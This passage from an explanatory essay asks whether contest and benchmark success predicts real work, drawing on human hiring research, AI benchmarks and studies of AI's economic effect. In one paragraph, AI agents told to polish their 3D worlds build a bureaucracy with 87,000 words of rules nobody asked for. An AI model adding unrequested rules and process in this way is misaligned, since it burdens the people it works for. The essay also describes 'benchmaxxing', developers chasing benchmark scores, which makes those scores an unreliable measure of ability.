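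The link between olympiad success and later scientific prizes is weaker outside mathematics. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) compared the medallists of five science olympiads with the winners of 126 scientific awards between 2010 and 2023. One in 56 IMO gold medallists had won a major prize, compared with one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful of the ten universities compared. But IMO contestants won only 11 prizes outside mathematics, and the paper found none won by biology olympiad contestants. Even in mathematics, about 87% of prizes went to people who had never competed at the IMO.

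A medal may also help a career directly, for example by getting its owner into a better university, and Agarwal and colleagues don't establish how much of the link this explains. The outcomes they measure are academic, and few jobs resemble mathematical research, so these studies don't show whether a medallist would make a better accountant or project manager.

### Ability tests and work samples

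Psychologists have studied a wider range of jobs by correlating applicants' or employees' test scores with measures of their performance at work. A correlation of 0 means the test is useless for prediction, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary, which was the standard one for many years, gave a correlation of 0.51 for general ability tests and 0.54 for work samples, in which applicants do part of the job.

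Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that many estimates of how well hiring tests predict job performance were too high because of a faulty correction. If a firm hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores will vary little, and the test will seem to predict performance less well than it would among all applicants. Researchers raise their estimates to correct for this effect, called range restriction. But they had usually based the size of the correction on studies of firms that had hired using the test. In about 80% of studies, researchers tested existing employees whom the firm had chosen in some other way, so their results needed much less correction.

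Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the old and revised figures side by side:

| Selection method | Correlation with job performance, 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
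| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

If test scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.31 means that someone in the top half on the test has a 60% chance of being in the top half at work. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) analyzed this century's data, covering 153 samples and 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.22, which lowers that chance to 57%. Some researchers, including Oh, Le and Roth, think the revised figures correct too little. Sackett and colleagues reply that a larger correction would make sense only if firms had hired very selectively, using methods very similar to the test under study.

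The best methods in the revised ranking are specific to the job. Sackett and colleagues connect this with an old distinction between "samples" of the work itself and "signs" of some broader quality the work is thought to require. For most jobs, a contest medal is a sign. It is better evidence that someone will learn quickly than that they will do the job well, because ability tests have long been strong predictors of performance in training.

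This part of the inference is especially doubtful for AI. In one Epoch AI benchmark, models play a long strategic board game repeatedly. They play reasonably well from the start, but as of August 2026 they had improved little or not at all with experience.

### Contest winners at Google

Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, said in a talk that being a contest winner had turned out to be a "negative factor for performing well on the job". According to *Berkson's paradox* (2015), he suggested that winners were used to producing a solution fast and moving on.

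The analysis behind the remark was weaker than it sounded. In *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, Furrow (2017) explains that a team at Google built a model in the mid-2000s to find which employee traits predicted good performance. Furrow, who used to lead engineering for Google's own contest, writes that the model recorded only whether people had taken part in contests, so the winner of a major international contest got the same label as someone who had lost a weak regional one. He admits that some of his account is hearsay. Norvig later wrote that the correlation had appeared in a small initial data set and disappeared when Google gathered more data.

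There may therefore have been nothing to explain. But how a firm hires can produce a negative correlation even when contest skill does no harm. Suppose that half of a firm's applicants have won contests, half have good judgement, and the two strengths are independent. The firm hires anyone with at least one.

| Applicants | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Contest success and good judgement | 100 | Hired |
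| Contest success only | 100 | Hired |
| Good judgement only | 100 | Hired |
| Neither | 100 | Rejected |

Of the 200 contest winners on the staff, 100 have good judgement. The other 100 employees all have it, because the firm rejected applicants who had neither strength. The correlation between winning contests and having good judgement is zero among the applicants and −0.5 among the staff. A manager who looked only at the staff might stop hiring contest winners, even though winners who apply are just as likely as other applicants to have good judgement.

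Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, and it can even reverse a positive correlation. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) describes a simulation in which contest skill and real ability have a slight positive correlation. When the simulated firm hired perfectly, the correlation among its staff was almost 0.2, but it became negative when the firm gave contests too much weight. Furrow thinks Google gave them too much weight in the early 2000s. It hired him as an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, a good contest result and no experience.

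Another of Norvig's observations fits the same explanation. In a 2009 interview quoted in *Interviewing* (2010), he said that one of the best indicators of success at Google was getting the worst possible score in one job interview. People hired despite such a score must have impressed someone else a great deal.

### Far more practice

The human evidence comes from people with limited time to practise. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique, and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks AI models are like the first student, only more so, because developers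 train them on every contest problem they can find and on variations of those problems.

The comparison depends on the fact that either more practice or more general ability can produce the same score. Suppose a student's contest score equals their general ability plus 10 points for every tenfold increase in practice beyond the first hour. A student who practises for 100 hours gains 20 points, and one who practises for 10,000 hours gains 40. If both score 90, the first has a general ability of 70 and the second has 50. An employer who knew only their scores would think them equally able.

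Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer mathematics papers than contestants from rich countries with the same IMO score. They considered a similar explanation, that contestants from low-income countries may have trained harder for the IMO, in which case the same score would reflect less ability. But rich countries presumably have better training camps, and weaker universities or a lack of money in low-income countries could also explain the difference. The result therefore only weakly supports Sutskever's argument.

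Like Karpathy, Sutskever suspects that developers design training tasks that resemble the tests. Epoch AI calls the extreme case "benchmaxxing", where a developer pursues high scores while its models lag in the abilities the tests are meant to measure. A test then loses construct validity even if it hasn't changed, because training on similar tasks can raise a model's score without improving those abilities to the same degree.

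He offered no measurements, and when Patel asked what the second student had that corresponded to a model's training, he could only call it the "it" factor. AI models have since done better in mathematics than his comparison would suggest. Little more than a year after their first gold-medal scores, AI systems were proving conjectures that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Developers had also improved the models in other ways by then, so contest practice may not explain the success in research, but it clearly didn't prevent it. In mathematics, then, contest success came before research success in AI, as it does in people. His comparison is more persuasive for work that is less like a contest.

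### A different mix of abilities

An employer can assume that any contest medallist has many everyday abilities, such as copying a table from one document to another, recognising that a colleague is annoyed, and remembering what somebody said last week. Recruiters seldom test for these abilities because nearly every applicant has them.

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that this reasoning fails for machines. Computers could already do well at intelligence tests and draughts, but they did very badly at perception and movement that a one-year-old manages easily. This pattern is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that people find these skills effortless because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a computer.

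Moravec's paradox describes the machines of his time and isn't a law. Computers have since become good at recognising faces and speech. But a similar mismatch appeared in 2025, when models that could complete hour-long programming tasks failed at some office tasks that take people two minutes. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence". In people, one skill often predicts similar skills, but an AI model can be excellent at one problem and fail at another that looks similar.

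By late 2026 the gaps had become harder to describe. Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI", or uneven artificial general intelligence, because it still falls well short of human experts in some areas. It needed only one request to turn a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console with six games, although he knew of no public instructions for this. It also wrote a business plan that would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had submitted it.

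The model's weaknesses were in taste and judgement. Mollick asked it to make a fun version of a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, a fifteen-week course website with tests. The next was a childish game about ringing bells. When he asked it to explain why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered, it wrote confident readings without considering what Auden had said about the poems. It fixed each problem within minutes after he pointed it out, but noticed none of them itself.

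It also had trouble stopping at the right point. 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese article about Mollick's experiments, describes how he had the model lead a group of AI agents in building 3D worlds. The agents made 328 worlds of uneven quality in the first two days. He told them to stop building new worlds and polish the existing ones. Within days the agents created a bureaucracy to manage the polishing, with 87,000 words of rules.

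These are one experienced user's impressions of tasks he chose himself, and he says he can't always tell whether the model lacks taste or he failed to explain what he wanted. The gaps also change over time. His earlier essay *The Shape of AI* notes that AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their models back, and that mathematical ability improved rapidly once weakness in it became an obvious barrier. Still, a person who could do all this work would very probably have noticed that the course was dull, and an employer would be wrong to assume the same of the model.

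### Why benchmark scores rise together

Epoch AI finds that benchmark scores are highly correlated, even across apparently different fields, so a model's score in one field helps predict its score in another. This correlation makes Epoch's general index possible, and it is the best evidence that a high score in mathematics indicates ability beyond mathematics.

Epoch AI offers two possible explanations. AI companies may work on each field separately, for instance by buying training data for each, and make sure every new model improves in all of them. Or the scores may reflect an underlying general ability, like IQ in people. That ability might have to do with how much text a model can reason about coherently.

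A simple trend could account for part of the correlation under either explanation. Newer models beat older ones at most things, so scores in any two fields will rise together over the years, just as children's vocabularies grow along with their feet. Comparing models from about the same time removes most of this effect. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these figures for two of them:

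| Epoch AI index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but another model was slightly better at software. Models can differ more on actual work. Two later models roughly tied on the overall index but finished 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own tasks.

If companies improve each field separately, models should make little progress in fields that developers have ignored, but if benchmark scores reflect a general ability, models should improve there too. Models have made progress at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which favours a general ability, at least for tasks with a definite answer. But correlations between benchmarks cover only the kinds of work that somebody has turned into a benchmark, so they can't show whether a model that improves on every benchmark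 also becomes better at judging when a piece of work is finished.

Employers partly overcome the weakness of individual hiring tests by combining them. In Sackett and colleagues' revised figures, six methods together reach a correlation of 0.61 with job performance, well above any one of them. This works best when the methods measure different things. If two tests each have a correlation of *r* with performance and a correlation of *c* with each other, their average has a correlation of

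*r*√(2 / (1 + *c*)).

Two tests that each correlate 0.3 with job performance have a combined correlation of 0.37 with it if they correlate 0.3 with each other, but only 0.31 if they correlate 0.9 with each other. A company choosing an AI model therefore gains little from a second benchmark that closely tracks the first. It would probably learn more from a small trial on its own work, because the trial samples the job itself instead of adding another indirect indicator of performance.

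## The argument that task selection explains AI's limited economic effect

AI systems keep overtaking people on new benchmarks, but their effect on the economy seems to be growing more slowly. Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI call this a "productivity paradox" and attribute it partly to the choice of easily graded tasks for tests and to training aimed at those tests. To explain AI's limited economic effect in this way, the argument needs five premises:

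1. AI is extremely good at contest-like tasks.
2. Its economic effect is small for a system with that much skill.
3. Most valuable work lacks some or all of the properties of contest tasks.
4. AI does worse when those properties are missing.
5. This shortfall, and not something else, keeps the economic effect small.

AI has earned perfect olympiad scores and proved famous conjectures, so there is little doubt about its skill at contest-like tasks. Most paid work plainly depends on unstated aims, private context or human judgement, although nobody has measured how much depends on each. AI usually does worse on such work. Models did worse on METR's messier tasks than task length predicted, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed its tests, and the best agent still fails more than half of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. The lack of a guarantee that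 a task can be solved is a partial exception, since AI has proved open conjectures without one. The size and cause of AI's economic effect are much less certain.

The choice of tasks could matter in two ways. When developers test models on convenient tasks, the scores may lead people to expect too much. This can explain why people find the economic effect surprisingly small, but not why it is small, since the scores don't reduce what businesses produce. When developers train models on the same kind of task, the models get less practice at other work. The resulting weaknesses could limit what businesses produce and so help explain why the effect is small.

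### How small the effect is

Whether AI's economic effect is limited depends on what one measures. AI companies' sales are no longer weak. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast. These companies now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output.

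But revenue is a poor measure of what customers gain. A firm might pay $100 for AI and save $1,000, or pay for a tool its staff never open and gain nothing. Even very large sales for one company can also be small relative to a national economy. American GDP is about $34 trillion a year, so an AI company with annual sales of $50 billion would have revenue equal to about 0.15% of it.

AI has also raised GDP through the construction of data centres. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used a large Federal Reserve economic model to compare the American economy with how it would have fared without the data-centre boom. It estimated that building and equipping data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The accompanying rise in share prices, which makes shareholders more willing to spend, brought the total to about 0.6%. The effect of construction is small mainly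 because so much of the equipment is imported. Spending on data centres had risen 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imports.

Neither figure measures how useful AI is. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the centre then stands idle. Productivity, the amount people produce in an hour of work, is a better guide. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

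American productivity growth has picked up, and economists disagree about why. EIG, a think tank, discusses a rise from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, which would leave GDP per person 7% higher after a decade. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks companies are starting to benefit from AI. He describes a J-curve, in which companies first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology and see the gains later.

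Carollo and colleagues think most of the pickup began too early for AI to have caused it. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjustments for the business cycle. When demand is strong, companies work their existing staff and machines harder, which can raise output per hour without better technology. AI could still have started contributing after the pickup began. As EIG points out, the longer the pickup lasts, the more plausible it becomes that AI is an important cause.

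In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report on a survey of American firms whose executives thought AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains. The executives may be too optimistic, but the gap could also reflect a delay. The gains seem to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs, and a new product can take a while to add to a company's sales.

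Whether the effect is small for such a skilled system also depends on what one expected. Acemoglu (2024), in *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist*, predicted that AI would raise American total factor productivity by only about 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is the part of output that comes from better methods and technology rather than from more workers or equipment. Under his forecast, almost no effect should be visible in the figures for 2026. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, had predicted that AI would raise global GDP by 7% over a decade, which should be easier to notice.

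Timing makes the mismatch look worse than it is. Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before AI proved most of the famous conjectures, and it is unreasonable to expect national statistics to reflect skills that were only a few months old. A mathematical proof also has almost no market value when it first appears. AI's effect on economy-wide productivity looks small so far, but nobody yet knows how small it is for the AI systems of late 2026.

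### Slow adoption

AI might already be good enough to do a lot of work that it isn't yet used for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will take decades. Researchers can improve AI within months, but companies then have to build dependable products, and their customers have to change established rules and routines. These steps take even longer in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous.

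Electricity is a common precedent. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) explained that manufacturers used to arrange factories around large central engines, which drove the machines through belts. Electric motors allowed a different kind of factory, but only for owners willing to redesign theirs.

American companies do seem to be at an early stage of adopting AI. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use it lightly or not at all, and Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow. People also misjudge what AI can do. Epoch AI cites an online challenge in which people predicted whether GPT-4 could do various tasks. The typical participant did worse than they would have by giving every task a 50% chance.

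But people may also avoid AI because it doesn't help them. In a 2025 survey by Lockey and colleagues, which Epoch AI also cites, 27% of respondents never deliberately used AI at work. Of these, 58% said AI tools were "not helpful, required or used" in their jobs, while 14% said they didn't understand how to use them and 12% didn't trust them. The most common answer combines several reasons, so it doesn't show how many people had tried AI and found it useless. Still, low adoption and AI's weaknesses may not be separate causes of its limited economic effect.

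The history of the farm tractor, another of Rinehart's precedents, is ambiguous in the same way. Tractors spread quickly for the few jobs that early models could do, and more widely once manufacturers made them more versatile. Someone who counted tractors in the early years might have blamed slow adoption on cautious farmers, when it was partly due to the machine's limitations.

### Acemoglu's easy and hard tasks

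Acemoglu's forecast multiplies two numbers. He estimated that AI could meaningfully affect about 4.6% of the tasks in the American economy within ten years, and that it would bring average gains of about 14% on those tasks:

4.6% × 14% ≈ 0.64%.

Acemoglu's own figure of 0.66% differs only through rounding. Both inputs are based on AI from 2024 and earlier. If AI affected twice as many tasks and produced twice the gain on each, productivity would rise by about 2.6%. He admitted that the uncertainty was huge and that AI might improve tremendously or transform science, but he thought this unlikely.

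*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the paper behind the forecast, distinguishes tasks that are easy for AI to learn from those that are hard. An easy task has a clear link between actions and outcomes, and a reliable measure of success. A hard task depends heavily on context and has no objective measure of success for a system to learn from. Resetting a customer's password is easy in this sense, and deciding how to treat a patient with several vague symptoms is hard.

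This distinction overlaps heavily with the task-selection argument, since hard tasks are neither self-contained nor verifiable. But it makes little difference to Acemoglu's forecast, which falls only from 0.66% to between 0.5% and 0.6% when he allows for hard tasks. His forecast is low mainly because he excludes so much work from the start, including construction, cleaning and other physical jobs, and jobs with a central social element. The modest 14% gain explains much of the rest.

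Task selection can't explain all of AI's limited economic effect, because some work is physical. Epoch AI notes that, by some measures, people could do only about 35% of the tasks in the American economy remotely. An AI system confined to a computer can't lay bricks, even when the job resembles a contest problem in having complete drawings and a wall that an inspector could easily check.

### Bottlenecks

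Even if everyone adopts AI and it is superb at part of a job, the rest of the job can limit the total. Suppose that 40% of a worker's time goes on contest-like tasks, and AI makes those tasks ten times faster. They now take 4% of the original time, and the other work still takes 60%. A job that used to take 100 hours takes 64, so the worker can produce

1 ÷ (0.60 + 0.04) ≈ 1.56

times as much. If somebody also has to spend 8% of the original time checking the AI's work, the job takes 72 hours and output rises only 1.39-fold.

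In general, if *s* is the share of time that AI speeds up, *k* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *c* is the extra checking time as a share of the original total, output is multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k* + *c*).

| Change | Hours per job | Output compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 1.00 |
| Contest-like part ten times faster | 64 | 1.56 |
| The same, with 8 hours of checking | 72 | 1.39 |
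| Contest-like part instant, with 8 hours of checking | 68 | 1.47 |
| Contest-like part ten times faster, 8 hours of checking, and the other work takes a quarter less time | 57 | 1.75 |

Making the contest-like tasks instant instead of ten times faster saves only four more hours, while cutting the time spent on the other work by a quarter saves 15. AI developers could therefore make great progress on contest-like tasks while adding very little to the worker's output. The calculation assumes that the worker spends the saved time on more of the same jobs and that somebody wants the extra output. If either assumption fails, the gain is smaller.

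The calculation also doesn't depend on why the other 60% stays slow. AI might be bad at that work, as the task-selection argument requires. But the work could also stay slow even if AI would do it well, because the law requires a person to sign a document, a machine takes three days to run a test, or customers have only so much time to try new products.

### Software as a test

Software is a good place to compare these explanations because adoption is high and programs can check much of the work, which makes it more like a contest than most jobs are. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 70% of developers used AI every day. If slow adoption were the main obstacle, software should by now show large gains in finished products. If the main obstacle were AI's weakness at work less like a contest, the gains should be large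 for writing code and smaller for work that depends more on context and judgement.

Early experiments gave conflicting results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers given an AI autocomplete tool, which suggests code as they type, completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. In a 2025 METR study, 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

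The developers in METR's trial already knew their projects well, so they had context that the AI tools lacked. That fits the task-selection argument, but the tools have since changed. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), which would let them do about 22% more work in the same hours. The new developers took 4% less time (confidence interval 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

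METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. This is the opposite of the selection in benchmarks, which tend to leave out work that AI does badly. Some developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR concluded in its February progress report that recent models probably speed developers up materially, but its trial can't show by how much.

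### A company that doubled its output

Company records avoid some of these problems, although they lack a randomised comparison. He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double each engineer's merged pull requests (proposed changes to the code) within a year. The average active developer went from submitting 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase that is too large to call weak.

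AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes that affected all developers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other methods put the increase at about 14% and 18%. Neither figure was statistically significant at the 5% level, but He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that builds up with use.

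The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and a larger share added features or fixed faults, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But the researchers couldn't measure what the extra code was worth to customers. The code also became expensive to produce. Spending on one of the company's AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

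Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the gain was 12%, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Older code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, so the difference fits the idea that AI does worse without context. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations.

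Code review became a bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

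The company therefore got past the bottleneck partly by having people check less. This didn't obviously cause trouble, since the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. But that share is a crude measure of quality. METR's maintainers rejected code for faults such as poor style, which can slow later work but don't necessarily lead anyone to undo the change.

### From code to finished software

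In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gains through to released software. Using records from more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases rose by only 30%.

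The drop is even steeper for interactive agents alone. They raised the lines of code developers changed by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. AI tends to write long-winded code, which inflates the line count, but that doesn't explain why releases rose so much less than pull requests.

Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily extra code can make up for limited human effort at the next stage, such as organising and reviewing the changes. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so more of one is useless without more of the other. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one can replace the other. Their estimate is 0.25, which is quite close to fixed proportions.

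They also estimate that a 1% increase in the output of one stage initially raises the output of the next by about 0.75%, if human effort stays the same. With these two values, their model implies that even an unlimited supply of free code would raise the next stage's output by no more than

0.25^(−1/3) − 1 ≈ 59%.

The model is very simplified, and Demirer and colleagues fitted it only to autocomplete. Agents raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by more than it predicted, probably because they also help with those later stages. Bottlenecks can therefore move as AI improves, and the gap between code and releases may narrow.

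New software also needs users. About 100,000 new apps reached Apple's App Store in April 2026, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. On Apple's store, the share of new apps that got fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

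The reason for these bottlenecks matters for the task-selection argument. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer says people have to do some of the later tasks because AI isn't good at them. He also blames work practices that predate AI, and thinks AI tools can clear bottlenecks that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Developers must still test and polish an app until it meets a need, which is much less like a contest task than writing a function that passes a set of tests. The fall from 180% to 30% could therefore reflect AI's weaknesses, bottlenecks that would exist without those weaknesses, or both.

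The two studies differ on why the gains grew over time. In the study by He and colleagues, developers gained more as they used AI more, but AI users showed no clear additional gain after new models came out. This suggests that people need time to learn, which supports the slow-adoption explanation. Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Claude Code soon after its release. Their gains fell and then levelled off for months before rising sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. This suggests that the earlier models had limited their gains.

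Neither result is decisive. By the last model release in He and colleagues' study, only 36 developers were still working without AI, too few for a precise comparison. The researchers also had no record of which model each developer used. Any other change around the release of Opus 4.5 could have contributed to the rise that Demirer and colleagues observed.

### Scientists' untested hypotheses

Scientific research has a similar pattern, with a different bottleneck. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research, but many also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

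A backlog grows when one stage of work speeds up and the next doesn't. If a laboratory's scientists can test only ten hypotheses a month, and AI raises the number of promising ones they think of from ten to 15, the backlog will grow by five every month. The scientists could truthfully say that AI saves them time, even though it hasn't yet led them to test any more hypotheses.

The slow stage is often physical. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that AI is helping less in the laboratory than elsewhere. An experiment can have exact instructions and a clear result and still take weeks because cells take time to grow. The more general bottleneck explanation predicts a bottleneck there, but the task-selection argument doesn't. Codreanu allows for both explanations, saying in an interview in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026)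 that discovery still depends on kinds of work that AI may not yet do very well.

Checking AI's output also uses up some of the time it saves. In Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), scientists reported spending a substantial amount of time on verification. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, for instance by asking for a check or a revision. They did so more often when a request required more scientific expertise.

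These are early figures, and Codreanu and colleagues relied on scientists' own estimates of the time they saved. METR's first trial showed that people can be quite wrong about how much AI speeds them up. Google and OpenAI staff wrote much of this research, and both companies sell AI to scientists, although a finding that bottlenecks limit AI's benefits is unlikely to help them sell it.

### Comparing the explanations

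The evidence fits the three main explanations to different degrees:

| Finding | AI is weaker on less contest-like work | Adoption is slow | Later stages are bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most firms use AI lightly or not at all | Predicted if AI isn't useful enough for their work | Predicted | Not predicted |
| Code increases much more than releases | Predicted if later work needs more context and judgement | Not predicted, since these developers had adopted AI | Predicted |
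| AI helps more with newer code | Predicted | Possible if teams with older code change more slowly | Not predicted |
| Gains grow as people use AI more | Not predicted | Predicted | Not predicted |
| Gains rise when a better model appears | Predicted if it is better at the work that held people back | Not predicted | Not predicted unless it relieves a bottleneck |
| New apps increase but their total use doesn't | Possible if the apps are poor | Possible if users are slow to find them | Predicted |
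| Scientists' untested hypotheses pile up | Only partly predicted, because many delays are physical | Not predicted | Predicted |

Acemoglu's account makes much the same predictions as the first column, but adds that AI can't reach most physical and social work at all.

The software studies make it hard to believe that slow adoption is the only cause of AI's limited economic effect, because finished output lagged even among people who used AI heavily. So do Epoch AI's tests on its own work, where the staff already use AI constantly. But the studies don't show that AI's weakness on less contest-like work is the only cause either. Part of the gap comes from limited reviewing time, slow experiments and customers with no need for another app. The fifth premise is therefore too strong, though AI's weakness on such work probably does limit its economic effect.

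None of these studies estimates how much of the effect each explanation accounts for. Epoch AI listed three reasons why AI had automated so little work by 2025: success in one field is weak evidence of success in another, AI isn't reliable enough, and real tasks are hard to separate from one another. But it found it hard to judge how much each reason mattered. *Position* (Lee, 2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on work, explains why the available data make such questions difficult. Firms adopt AI where they expect the largest benefits, so the firms that use it aren't a fair sample. A shortage of workers can lead a firm to adopt AI, which then changes how many workers the firm needs. Researchers also seldom know how intensively people use AI, because companies keep most of the records private.

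Even perfect data might not give a unique answer, because the causes interact. Suppose half the workers in an industry use AI and each produces 1.39 times as much as before, as in the example with 8 hours of checking. The industry's output is then about 19% higher than it would be without AI.

| Change | Increase in output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Half the workers use current AI | 19% |
| All the workers use current AI | 39% |
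| Half use an AI that also cuts the other work by a quarter | 38% |
| All use the better AI | 75% |

Full adoption alone would add about 19 percentage points, and better AI alone about 18. Together they would add 56, much more than their sum, because better AI is worth more when more people use it. So the missing output can't be divided exactly between slow adoption and AI's weaknesses.

A more useful experiment would change one thing at a time. A large company could randomly give some teams better access to AI, others more reviewers, and others both, then count the finished products that customers used. If more reviewers helped as much as better access to AI, the company would know that its main problem wasn't the kind of task developers had trained the models on.
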